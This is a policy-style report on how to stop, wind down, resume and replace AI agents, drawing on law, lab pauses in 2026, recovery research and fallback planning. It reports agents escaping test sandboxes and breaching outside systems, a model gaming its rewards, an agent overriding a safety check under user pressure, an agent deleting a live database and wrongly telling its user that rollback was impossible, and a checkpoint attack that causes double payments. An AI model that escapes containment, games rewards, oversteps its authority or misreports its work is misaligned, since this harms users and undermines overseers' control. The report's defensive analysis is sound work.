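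Because essential activity is exempt, someone has to decide beforehand which agents will keep working through even the widest halt. Tomašev and colleagues also want overseers to track every process that an agent has started or delegated elsewhere. If an agent hands work to five others and each of those hands work to five more, stopping the first leaves 30 running. They add that a stop needs a procedure for safe resumption, in case it proves unwarranted. This design is for markets that hardly exist yet, and nobody has shown that it works. It does suggest that even people who want a reliable stop expect it to need many supporting mechanisms.

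### The law

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to let human overseers interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that allows it to "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state. It also presupposes that one exists, although its high-risk class includes safety components in critical infrastructure such as electricity supply, where a halt may itself be dangerous.

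*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) adds that whether an agent has reached a safe state depends on which part of it someone stopped. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, identifies at least six places to intervene: the model, its interfaces to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors beneath them and the power supply. If the provider stops the model, instructions it has already issued may still take effect. If the deployer cuts off one tool, the program may try another. Cutting the power may destroy the logs that investigators need. Different companies often control these parts, so there may be no single company that can stop the whole agent.

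Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain binding stop requirements:

- the EU AI Act
- California's AI Transparency Act
- China's 2023 measures on generative AI and its 2026 measures on human-like AI
- two Korean framework acts
- Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence

Only the EU act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law apply to a system in operation. In the EU, a running system's overseers and deployer can stop it, but no public authority can use the stop button. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, unless the recipient has good cause to refuse. In Vietnam, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and state agencies can also require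 a suspension or recall.

The other binding provisions mostly act on a service or its use. California's act, for instance, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has removed the system's ability to label AI-made content, but the system keeps running for everyone else. None of the forty instruments provides for a halt in several places at once. California's bill S.B. 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

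Perez also examined about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, which two language models coded independently. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents retained, nobody stopped the system. In 632 incidents a stop was possible but absent, and in 506 of those the missing element was legal authority. This gives only limited support to the idea that stopping is technically easy, because much of the result comes from harms such as deepfakes, which Perez chose to classify as legal gaps. Where the system was agentic, the missing element was usually technical.

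### The laboratories' pauses in 2026

Two AI companies halted parts of their own work in the summer of 2026, which is better evidence that stopping is tolerable. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered real computer systems during tests.

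When OpenAI discovered on 20 July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the container service that training runs relied on, then restored it with heavy restrictions, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from graded results, on the latest models it meant to release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that staff reviewed the halted workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume, giving priority to safety and alignment work. The largest planned training run restarted on 28 August. Some smaller ones were still on hold on 1 September, when the company published *Path to Astra* (2026).

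Much of OpenAI's reinforcement learning continued after it restricted one of its models. On 7 August the company found preliminary evidence that Astra, then an unreleased model, might have critical hacking capabilities, and restricted it to more secure environments. In the following week, the processors allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up about 85 per cent of the loss and implies that the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

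OpenAI has not said how much the pauses cost. It refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that its expanded monitoring needs roughly a fifth as much computing power as the models being monitored.

OpenAI had also paused its staff's access to a model built for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the model had failed in ways that tests before its internal release had missed. Before restoring limited access, the company replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved to test new safeguards, according to Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards*. The safeguards caught significantly more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated what they missed as low-severity.

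Anthropic's pauses were narrower. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside organisations' cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. For several weeks it also suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the sets of tasks and graders on which models train). By 31 August the evaluations were running again, but outside testers now had to seal their test environments by default, tell the model what was off limits and use a monitor that could end a run. Most reinforcement learning had also resumed, though some environments remained suspended pending a manual review or a better monitor. The new rules for testers did not affect customers using released models such as Claude Fable 5.

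Anthropic doesn't say how much disruption these pauses caused either, but it describes earlier measures whose disruption is easier to picture. In February it discarded three days of training on one model, Mythos Preview, because the model had learned to game its rewards, and resumed from an earlier saved copy. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. A security drive that began the same month took roughly 150 product engineers off their usual work and halted most new product features.

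OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed on how much to stop. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had said a pause on its own most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. Anthropic suspended particular environments and tests but continued other work on the models, which is consistent with that position.

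### Automatic shutdown

People made these decisions, and people are slower than software. Under the system that OpenAI described in August, the monitor is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent that acts every five seconds could take 720 actions in that hour.

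Axios reports that OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It also reports OpenAI's claim, made with knowledge of what the agents went on to do, that the current monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. If so, a delay of an hour would have mattered little in that case, though it could matter a great deal in a faster attack.

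Both companies already automate some stops. When a model tries to break out of one of Anthropic's test environments, a classifier can block the action before it runs, end the task and alert a person. OpenAI planned a similar monitor for customers' use of Astra. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, the company's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the programming interface stops. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks.

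A monitor that stops agents without waiting for a person's approval will sometimes stop them wrongly. If a company runs 10,000 agent tasks a day and the monitor wrongly stops one in a thousand, that is ten needless interruptions a day. These matter little when the agents are drafting reports, but they can be serious when one is routing emergency repairs.

### From training runs to deployed services

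The pauses show that development work tolerates delay. A training run's progress is saved in files that the company controls, so staff can halt the run, go back to an earlier copy and start again, as Anthropic did in February. Few people outside the company depend on the run from one hour to the next. OpenAI could also give most of the idle processors to other models, which must have made the pause cheaper.

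A deployed service may have none of these advantages. If an agent handles a water company's fault reports, pipes keep bursting while it is off, and a saved copy cannot restore the hours that customers spent waiting. The two companies paused work that they judged risky and could interrupt without serious harm, so their experience provides little evidence about the work they left running. Meanwhile, OpenAI was offering new services, including "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, which it described in a note added to the model's safety documentation on 29 September (OpenAI, 2026). The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June is a more direct test, because it took a released model away from people who were using it.

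Some deployed agents can still simply be stopped. If an agent that writes up meetings were off for a week, its users would take their own notes. A plain stop is suitable only if unnecessary stops cause little disruption, which the operator has to establish for each service and cannot infer from a laboratory's training schedule.

Even development work may become harder to interrupt. Until June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked fewer hours in total than its people did. By mid-August, they were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person. Several teams reported falling attendance at their sessions for helping researchers fix experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. If people lose the habit of doing this work, a two-week pause that covered the agents as well would disrupt work more than it did in 2026.

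## The view that an agent needs a planned wind-down

A plain stop can leave an agent's work in a worse state than if the agent had finished or never begun. On this view, operators should plan a wind-down in advance and use it whenever there is time, keeping the plain stop for emergencies. In the machinery standard's terms, an agent's normal stop would be category 1 rather than category 0.

### Four kinds of stop

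Perez compares four kinds of stop, using an escalator, a chemical plant, a railway and an AI agent as examples. The escalator is the simplest because its hazards are visible, anyone may press the button, and stopping usually makes riders safer. An abrupt stop can still injure people, so in the 1980s Washington's transit authority used a "glide stop" for non-emergencies, which brought the steps to a gentle halt within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres).

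A chemical plant has to be shut down in sequence because the chemical process continues after the machinery stops. Suppose two liquids react in a vessel and give off heat, while a pump circulates cooling water around it. If someone cuts all the power, the pump stops but the liquids already in the vessel keep reacting. The mixture gets hotter, which speeds up the reaction, and the pressure may rise until the vessel bursts or releases its contents. Operators therefore stop adding liquid first, keep the cooling on until the reaction has died down, and then switch off the pump.

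Part of this sequence can be automatic. Perez describes systems of sensors, control logic and valves that bring a plant to a defined safe state when a reading crosses a threshold. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also drives the process towards that state, so a sequenced shutdown can include fail-safe parts. For instance, a spring might close the feed valve while the cooling pump runs on a backup supply. Under American law, even when a federal court halts work that poses an imminent danger, the work must end "in a safe and orderly manner".

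A train that stops on the line endangers the one behind it, so stopping safely takes coordination. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules required the guard of a stalled train in London to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, placing small explosive charges on the rails to warn the next driver. Where a train stops also matters. If a passenger on a modern train pulls the alarm between stations, the driver can carry on to the next platform, where people can get off safely.

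An agent can present all these difficulties at once. Different companies often control its parts, so a stop may require coordination between them, the right sequence, and a check that whoever orders it has the authority to do so. Perez adds that a capable agent may try to defeat the stop. He argues that a stop needs a sequence because a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and a clean stop has to close each of them in turn. Yet he found no specified order for carrying out a stop in any of the forty AI governance instruments he examined.

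### What an abrupt halt leaves behind

If an operator kills an agent's process without preparation, scheduled tasks are not the only thing that may remain. There may also be:

- half-applied changes, as when an agent has moved 300 of 500 customers to a new price list
- calls with an unknown outcome, where the agent sent a request and stopped before the reply came
- locks, which reserve a record for one program and can keep every other program out until someone releases them
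- live credentials, such as a temporary access key that the agent created for another program
- delegated sub-agents, which may go on working with nobody supervising them

*Remediation*, Vanlightly's essay on recovering from agents' mistakes, describes a user who asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move his files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had succeeded and moved the files one at a time to a place that did not exist. Each move destroyed a file. Stopping halfway would have saved the remaining files but not recovered those already destroyed. When the user asked the agent to reverse the change, it couldn't, because its record of where the files were was wrong. A wind-down therefore has to check the systems the agent was working on as well as the agent's own record.

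A tool call with an unknown outcome is different from one that has failed. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks a service to create an invoice and gets no reply in time. The service may have created the invoice, may be about to create it, or may never create it. Repeating the request could produce two invoices, and giving up could leave the customer with none.

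### A wind-down, step by step

The order below is this report's own, though it draws on Perez and on research into how agents recover from failures.

1. **Block new effects.** Software outside the model refuses any call that would change something, and suspends scheduled tasks and sub-agents. Calls that only read data may continue.
2. **Settle pending calls.** The operator or a separate program asks each service what became of the requests sent to it.
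3. **Reach a consistent point.** Someone completes or reverses each half-applied change. In the price-list example, either all 500 customers move or all 500 stay.
4. **Revoke access.** The operator cancels the agent's credentials, including any it passed on, and releases its locks.
5. **Save the record.** A log of each action, its outcome and the evidence for it goes somewhere the agent cannot alter.
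6. **Notify.** The people who depend on the work learn that it has stopped, what remains undone and whom to ask.
7. **Hold.** The agent stays off until someone authorises a restart.

Revoking access comes fourth because the earlier steps need some access, for example to look up a payment or cancel an order. If the agent is suspect, a separate program with its own credentials can carry out those steps. The operator can also set a time limit after which all access lapses. This partly answers the objection that every extra step may fail, because a failed wind-down then still ends in a plain stop. The operator still bears any risk during the delay.

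The fifth step has some support in law. Perez notes that China's 2026 measures on human-like AI require a provider that stops a service over a major security threat to store the relevant records. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require companies to preserve a model's weights (its learned parameters) and operating data when the government orders a stop.

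Two railway accidents that Perez discusses show why the last two steps matter. In one, at Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked, but nobody told the passengers that it had, and the doors stayed shut. About thirteen people climbed out onto the track.

The other accident happened the same year in Quebec, where an engineer parked an oil train overnight on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic. He had applied too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the explosions killed 47 people. The train had stopped hours earlier, but its brakes did not keep it in place. A halted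 agent can similarly start running again if a cloud service automatically restarts crashed programs.

### Reversing finished steps

The third step may involve undoing actions that succeeded. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a method for this called a saga. Designers divide a long job into short steps, *T*₁ to *Tₙ*, and give each step a compensating transaction, *C*₁ to *Cₙ*, that reverses its effect. If the system has to abandon the job after step *k*, it runs *Cₖ* first and works back to *C*₁.

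Suppose an agent preparing for a new employee must open an email account, order a laptop and then book training. If the task stops after the laptop order, the system cancels the order and then closes the account. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones. The model used by Zhu and colleagues has a similar rule against reversing a step while anything that depends on it is in force or pending.

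As they point out, compensation is a new action and does not erase the original one. It needs its own permission, and it can time out, which leaves a second unknown outcome. Some effects, such as a message that someone has already read, have no compensation. Designers can limit the problem by putting such steps last, so that the new employee's welcome email goes out only when everything else is in place. Other people can also act on a saga's intermediate results; for example, the supplier may have shipped the laptop before the cancellation arrives.

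Reversing a change often depends on safeguards set up beforehand. Vanlightly lists logs written before each change, older versions of the data, and backups that the agent cannot modify. In one case he recounts, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a user's live database and told him that a rollback was impossible. The user tried one anyway and recovered the data.

### Ten thousand payments

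An agent might be paying 10,000 suppliers an average of £2,000 each when its operator stops it. At that point, the bank has confirmed 6,200 payments, 3,760 are unsent, and 40, worth £80,000, have an unknown outcome. If 36 of those 40 went through, the company would pay £72,000 twice by resending them all. If it treated all 40 as paid, four suppliers would be left unpaid, missing a total of £8,000.

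With a category 0 stop, the operator kills the process and revokes its credentials immediately. The bank still completes any of the 40 payments it has already accepted. Staff have to settle these later using their own access, and if the agent kept its confirmations only in memory, they have to check the other 6,200 payments as well.

With a category 1 stop, software first blocks the 3,760 unsent payments. A separate program then queries the bank about the 40 payments and saves the answers, and the operator revokes the credentials. If the block takes effect immediately, this prevents further payments at least as quickly as a category 0 stop. A category 1 stop is the better choice unless the operator has reason to doubt the block.

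A category 2 stop settles the 40 in the same way, but the paused agent keeps its credentials and memory and can resume within seconds. This is convenient if a fault at the bank caused the stop. It is a poor choice if the agent was at fault, because only the pause prevents it from accessing the company's money.

None of the three recovers the 6,200 confirmed payments. If the agent used the wrong account numbers, the company has to ask the recipients or their banks to return the money, and this form of compensation depends on their consent.

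Once someone has settled the 40, the company knows exactly who has been paid, and nothing more happens until someone acts. This resembles the minimal risk condition in driving, though the comparison is this report's own. The work has stopped in a stable state and the risk is lower than before, but 3,760 suppliers are still waiting, and the harm grows as their due dates pass. Perez discusses the end point as the "safe state" of the EU AI Act, and Zhu and colleagues write of certified completion, but both terms imply more than the payment agent has achieved.

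### Deciding on incomplete evidence

Zhu and colleagues designed a controller for cases like the 40 payments. It keeps a list of every possible state that fits the evidence so far, and after each new observation it removes the states that would have produced a different observation. A safety check then rejects any action that would cause a new violation in any state still on the list, however improbable.

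For a single payment, the reasoning might run as follows.

1. The request times out. The bank may have paid, may never have received the request, or may still be processing it.
2. The bank's records, which are up to date, show no payment. This rules out the first possibility, but resending is still unsafe because the original request may yet go through.
3. The bank's time limit for processing a request passes, and a second query finds nothing. Only a lost request fits the evidence, so the controller may resend.

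The controller can resend sooner if the request carries an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the bank recognise a repeat and ignore it. This protection ends when the key expires. The controller may also wait, continue with unrelated work, compensate for a reversible step or hand the case to a person.

In simulations of 37 cases, the planning controller could certify that the task was safely complete in 28. Three simpler policies did equally well, and planning saved only four units of simulated fees while requiring more computation. The researchers then put two language models in charge of 58 further cases in total, under the same safety check. The models reached certified completion in 9 cases when they received only the evidence, and in 30 when they also received the planner's recommended next action. The recommendations also reduced the number of proposals the models made from 399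 to 272.

The second result shows that advice helps a language model, but the study did not test advice based on simple rules, so it doesn't show that the advice has to come from a planner. The first result suggests that simple rules may be enough. With either a planner or simple rules, a conventional program could do much of the work of settling pending calls, which is useful when the agent is suspect. The main limitation is that the controller received a complete list of possible outcomes and delays, which a real bank may not publish. Even with that list, nine of the 37 cases remained uncertified, so a wind-down needs people who can take over what the program can't settle.

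### Conditions for resuming

Many agent systems save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state at particular moments. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, found that resuming a stopped agent from its latest checkpoint can go wrong even when the software restores the checkpoint perfectly, because the restored state may no longer match everything outside it.

They tested five systems on 347 benchmark tasks, for a total of 1,735 runs. In each run, they restored a randomly chosen checkpoint, repeated the later work where necessary, and checked for five kinds of failure.

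| What goes wrong | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint omits part of the agent's state | The agent's notes mark a file as checked, but the file comes back in an unchecked version | 67.2% |
| The checkpoint combines parts from different moments | Test results from after a repair return with code from before it | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | A restored list of recipients includes someone who has since left the company | 11.4% |
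| The agent takes a different path when it repeats the work | A new random sample of tests misses a defect that the first sample caught | 67.7% |
| The checkpoint predates an action that has already taken effect | The agent creates a second access key and loses track of the first | 2.3% |

These figures measure hazards rather than harm, because Wu and colleagues counted any mismatch that could make the task fail or change its outcome. The last kind of mismatch was rare because most of the tasks involved local files or simulated environments, with few lasting effects elsewhere, but it would be the most serious kind for the payment agent. If the operator restored a checkpoint from just after the 6,000th payment, the agent would treat 200 confirmed payments as unsent, and sending them again would cost £400,000.

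Saving the agent's state more often does not remove this problem, because a failure can still fall between an action and the record of it. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the record. When the system acted before recording, recovery failed in 90 workflows, typically by repeating the action. When it recorded first, recovery failed in 93, typically by skipping an action that had never happened. Neither order is safe by itself, although the failure rates are high because the researchers chose the worst moment to interrupt.

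An attacker can cause such a moment deliberately. In another of their demonstrations, an agent built with the LangGraph framework submits an approved payment and fetches the receipt in a single step, and LangGraph saves a checkpoint only after the whole step finishes. The attacker controls the receipt service and returns an error after the payment has gone through. The agent restarts from the earlier checkpoint, which shows the payment as approved but not yet sent, and pays again on the same approval.

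Wu and colleagues recommend idempotency keys, durable records of external actions, and transactions that tie an action to its record. They also advise saving exact values. In the runs, they found 1,357 phrases, such as "now" and "current state", whose meaning could change between the checkpoint and the restart.

Aviation offers a model for deciding when a restart is justified. When the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes, it set no date for the aircraft's return. It lifted the order in November 2020, once it had set out the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. Perez points out that the return depended on proof that the risk was gone rather than on completing the accident investigation. The EU's rules for driverless cars similarly allow a restart only once the cause of the stop is gone. No AI instrument that Perez examined specifies who may authorise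 a return to service, or on what evidence.

For an agent, these findings suggest five conditions:

- Someone other than the agent has evidence that the cause is gone.
- Every action taken before the stop has a known outcome, recorded somewhere that a rollback cannot erase.
- The agent's memory, files and record of progress all come from the same moment.
- Someone has rechecked the outside facts that the work relies on, such as account numbers and permissions.
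- No approval covers an action that the agent has already taken once.

The payment agent might meet all five conditions within an hour if the cause was a fault at the bank. If the cause was an unexplained change in the agent's behaviour, meeting the first condition could take weeks, and the company would have to pay the other 3,760 suppliers another way.

### Pressure to carry on

A wind-down takes longer than a plain stop, which gives users time to press the agent to finish the job. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents behave under such pressure, using 1,072 generated scenarios that cover five classes of failure. One class is failing to respond properly to monitoring, interruption, correction or audit.

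In each test, a language model plays an insistent user for up to four turns while the agent works with simulated tools, and other models judge whether the agent acted safely. In one scenario, the agent is about to close a building permit file when it checks the source records and finds that a fire-safety inspection is outstanding. After two more messages urging it on, it closes the file anyway.

Across 12 agents and 25,728 tests, the judges rated 47.1 per cent of runs unsafe on average, and several agents exceeded 70 per cent. The average covers all five classes, so it doesn't measure how often agents mishandle an interruption, and the scenarios were designed to provoke failures. The models tested, which include GPT-4o-mini from 2024, are also older than the strongest now available. An explicit warning about the limits of the agent's authority reduced unsafe behaviour in most classes but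 did not eliminate it. This is a reason to have software outside the model enforce the first step of a wind-down, instead of asking the agent to stop making changes.

### The objection that nobody knows the tasks in advance

Operators can write a shutdown procedure for a chemical plant because it runs the same process every day. A general-purpose agent may pay invoices in the morning and reorganise a database in the afternoon, perhaps by a series of steps nobody has used before. Its operator cannot design and rehearse a wind-down for every task, and an unrehearsed one may do damage of its own.

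One reply is to design the wind-down around the agent's tools, which are known in advance even when its tasks are not. For each tool, the operator records how to check the outcome of a call, how long a request can stay pending, whether repeating it is safe and what would reverse it. Zhu and colleagues describe a provider's capabilities in much this way. An agent with 50 tools needs 50 entries, however many tasks it performs. But the entries do not show what counts as a consistent point for a particular task. Suppose an agent changes the prices for 300 customers and emails them about the change. The database tool's entry shows how to restore the old prices, but not that the customers have already been told about the new ones.

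The agent could supply the missing information by filing a wind-down plan before it starts each task that lists a compensation for every step that has one. A person or a separate program would approve the plan and store it out of the agent's reach. This suits work that follows a plan, but agents often change course as they learn more, and each change would need a new entry. The plan would also reflect the agent's understanding of the task, which may later turn out to be wrong.

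Perez proposes making fewer actions final. The law could require a delay between an instruction and its irreversible effect, so that a bank holds a transfer before settling it, a deleted file stays recoverable for a time, and a message waits before it goes out. If the bank held each supplier payment for an hour, the operator could cancel the most recent ones without needing anyone to agree to return the money. Because delay has drawbacks, Perez would apply the rule only to actions whose potential harm justifies it and exempt those where waiting is dangerous.

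An operator can also settle for a partial wind-down. Blocking new effects, saving the record, notifying people and holding the agent are much the same for every task, and settling pending calls depends mainly on the tools. Only the third step, reaching a consistent point, requires understanding the task. The operator can leave that step to people and give them an accurate list of what is unfinished. This works if those people are available, know how to do the job and can begin before the delay causes serious harm.

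## The view that some agents must keep working through a failure

A wind-down ends with the work stopped, but some work can't stop for long. If an agent decides which ambulance goes to which call, people will still have heart attacks while staff settle its pending requests and look for a human dispatcher. On this view, such a role needs fail-operational design.

### When absence is the hazard

The argument is that people come to depend on some agents. A few years after giving dispatching to an agent, an ambulance service may have closed its old control room and moved the dispatchers to other work. Switching the agent off would then leave the city with no dispatching at all. As with reactor cooling, losing the function is itself dangerous, and could be more dangerous than most of the mistakes the agent might make.

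The function has to continue, whichever agent or person performs it. If another program can take over ambulance dispatch within seconds, the operator can stop a suspect agent at once and callers will still get ambulances. The service is then fail-operational even though the agent is only fail-safe. Without a substitute, the operator has to either keep the suspect agent running or stop the service.

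A substitute also lets the operator stop the agent on weaker evidence. Suppose a faulty agent would do £100,000 of damage. If an unnecessary stop also costs £100,000, stopping is the better choice only when the probability of a fault is above 50 per cent. A substitute that cuts the cost of an unnecessary stop to £2,000 lowers that threshold to about 2 per cent.

How quickly the substitute must start depends on the tolerable outage time, which is how long a function can stop before serious harm begins. If dispatching can stop for two minutes and the monitor takes 30 seconds to detect a failure, the substitute has 90 seconds to take over. A large model can take several minutes to load onto its processors, so a substitute that uses one would have to be running already. For an agent that orders a hospital's stationery, the tolerable outage time is probably weeks, and the hospital can look for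 a substitute after the agent has failed.

### Safe fallback

In 2024 the researcher Aaron Scher proposed that regulators require this kind of preparation. Under his scheme, "safe fallback", AI developers would design and test a way to take a widely used system offline and continue its work by safer means, such as a weaker but more trustworthy model. The stronger model would return once people had analysed the threat and fixed its cause.

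Scher compares this to the requirement that hospitals have backup power. He thinks AI differs mainly in that operators might trigger the fallback on purpose and that it is less obvious what should take over. He suggests weaker models as a first answer and leaves the rest to future research.

His main example is an imagined case in cyberdefence, which he wrote before GPT-5 existed. A company uses GPT-5 to watch for attacks on its network, and OpenAI receives credible reports that copies of GPT-5 are colluding to launch an attack. The response has four parts:

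1. OpenAI sends a fallback notice to customers who use GPT-5 for cyberdefence.
2. It immediately routes their requests to GPT-4 and adapts the prompts to suit the older model.
3. It becomes quicker to flag attempted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), and the company puts human security experts on call to watch alongside GPT-4.
4. GPT-5 returns after OpenAI has stopped the threat, analysed it and made the necessary fixes.

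In the meantime, the company operates in a degraded mode with a less capable guard, which an attacker might want. Anyone who could fake the reports of collusion could weaken the defences of every affected customer at once, so a fallback for a security function also needs a way to check that the alarm is genuine.

Scher argues for regulation because developers may not pay for enough protection on their own. The harm from a catastrophe would fall on society as a whole, while developers and their customers keep most of the profit from continued operation. If developers had to pay for fallbacks in advance, they and governments would find it easier to shut a system down when the danger was high.

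He says he is not confident in the ideas, had spent only about 15 hours on them, and doesn't know how they compare with other priorities in AI governance. His open questions include how many services need an immediate replacement, since each would probably need idle processors with a fallback model ready. He also asks what happens if the newest fully trusted model is many generations old, so that reverting to it would lose much of the performance, and whether the fallback model would share the flaw that prompted the switch.

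### Fallbacks that do not depend on AI

A weaker model still needs processors, a network and a company to run it. Perez argues that essential services should be able to manage without AI altogether. In one of his scenarios, a misaligned agent allocates a country's electricity. It diverts power to its own computation, which shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of the country's drinking water. Stopping the agent does not restart the plants. They take several days to regain capacity, and the population has no other supply.

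Losing such plants is a realistic possibility. Perez notes that in early September 2026 a cyanobacterial bloom shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity.

A standby agent would be of little use once the plants were down, because people would still lack water. The useful fallback is a reservoir and a rationing plan. If the reservoir holds two days' normal supply, cutting use to a quarter of the normal rate makes it last eight days, which may be long enough for the plants to recover.

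Perez would give hospitals, banks and utilities a legal duty to sustain a minimum level of essential services while AI is unavailable, such as enough capacity to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies. Rules for each sector would set this minimum, because interruptions do more harm in some sectors than in others.

A human fallback needs far fewer people if it only has to maintain a minimum level of service. An agent at a water company might handle 3,000 fault reports a day. If one person can handle 60 in a shift, replacing the agent completely would take 50 people every day. If only a tenth of the reports are urgent and the rest can wait, five people are enough.

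Existing law does not require this. Perez finds that American continuity rules for health care, banking and the electricity grid cover emergency operations and recovery, but that none requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI. Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system's robustness "may" be achieved through redundancy, including backup plans. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act is closer to Scher's idea. It lists moving an operation to a backup system or an earlier version among the measures the Secretary of Homeland Security should consider requiring.

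Perez adds some simpler protections. Equipment that an agent controls should have a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use without a password. His example is a child alone at home with an oven that an agent has allowed to overheat. He accepts that a manual control helps only with hazards that someone on the spot can interrupt. He also says that institutions should keep offline copies of essential records and test whether they can restore them, and that the supervising authority should plan how to work without the systems it may order stopped.

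### Five fallbacks compared

Scher and Perez discuss some of the available fallbacks, but neither compares them all. The fallbacks differ mainly in which failures they survive and what it takes to keep them ready.

| Fallback | Failures it covers | Failures it may share with the main agent | Cost of keeping it ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second instance of the same model | A crashed program or server; a data-centre outage, if it runs elsewhere | Any defect in the model, or its withdrawal | Up to twice the computing power, and an up-to-date copy of the agent's records |
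| Another developer's model | An outage or withdrawal at the first developer; some defects in the model | Cases that are hard for both; faults in shared tools; rules that restrict all strong models | A second contract, reserved capacity, and separate prompts and tests |
| Older or weaker model | New defects, and dangers that come from greater ability | Flaws common to both models; an outage at a shared developer | Reserved processors, and a developer willing to maintain the old model |
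| Conventional software | Any failure of an AI model | Bad data; loss of power or the network | Engineers to write and update it, for a narrower range of cases |
| People | Any failure of an AI model, and many software failures | Missing records; lost communications | Wages, training, and enough practice to keep their skills |

A second instance protects against the most common failures, such as a broken server, and can take over almost instantly. But if it copies the main agent's memory, it also copies any false information in it. If an attacker has planted an instruction in the agent's notes, the backup may follow it too.

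Before switching an agent to another developer's model, the operator has to run the same tests on both models, because models differ in how they call tools and interpret the same instruction. For example, a prompt that makes one model ask before cancelling an order may not have that effect on another. The operator also has to repeat the tests whenever either developer updates its model.

Conventional software often does the job less well but is easier to verify. A simple dispatching program could send the nearest free ambulance to each call. It wouldn't anticipate that an accident was about to block a bridge, but engineers could examine every rule in it beforehand.

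People are the most adaptable fallback, but they are usually the slowest to start, and they tire. Staff who can cover double shifts for a weekend can't do so for three weeks, so the plan has to specify how quickly each fallback can start and how long it can last.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, users lost access to two strong AI models at a few hours' notice. Anthropic had released one of them, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June. The other, Claude Mythos 5, was a version with fewer safeguards that went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 11 June, Amazon told the US government that its researchers had found a way past some of the safeguards.

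The next day went as follows, in US Eastern time:

- **1 p.m.** The government telephoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).
- **5.21 p.m.** Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models, as described in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it decided to withdraw both models from everyone.
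- **9.59 p.m.** Fable 5 stopped answering requests from a script that Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, had set to send it a greeting about once a minute. The error message told him to use Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model.

Before the cut-off, Anthropic had about nine hours from the telephone call and a little over four and a half from the directive. Willison had read the company's announcement by 9.01 p.m. and still had access, so an attentive customer had roughly an hour to prepare. In London, the cut-off came at almost 3 a.m. on a Saturday.

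Developers found automated tasks frozen halfway through, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Anthropic's other models remained available. A second instance of Fable 5 would not have helped, because the withdrawal applied to every copy.

On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, which Bove (2026) also reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms were to follow. The public had been without Fable 5 for between 18 and 19 days.

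Fable 5 also returned slightly changed. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests in routine coding more often, and these went to Opus 4.8 instead. A customer whose agent depended on Fable 5 for such work couldn't assume that it would behave as it had before the withdrawal.

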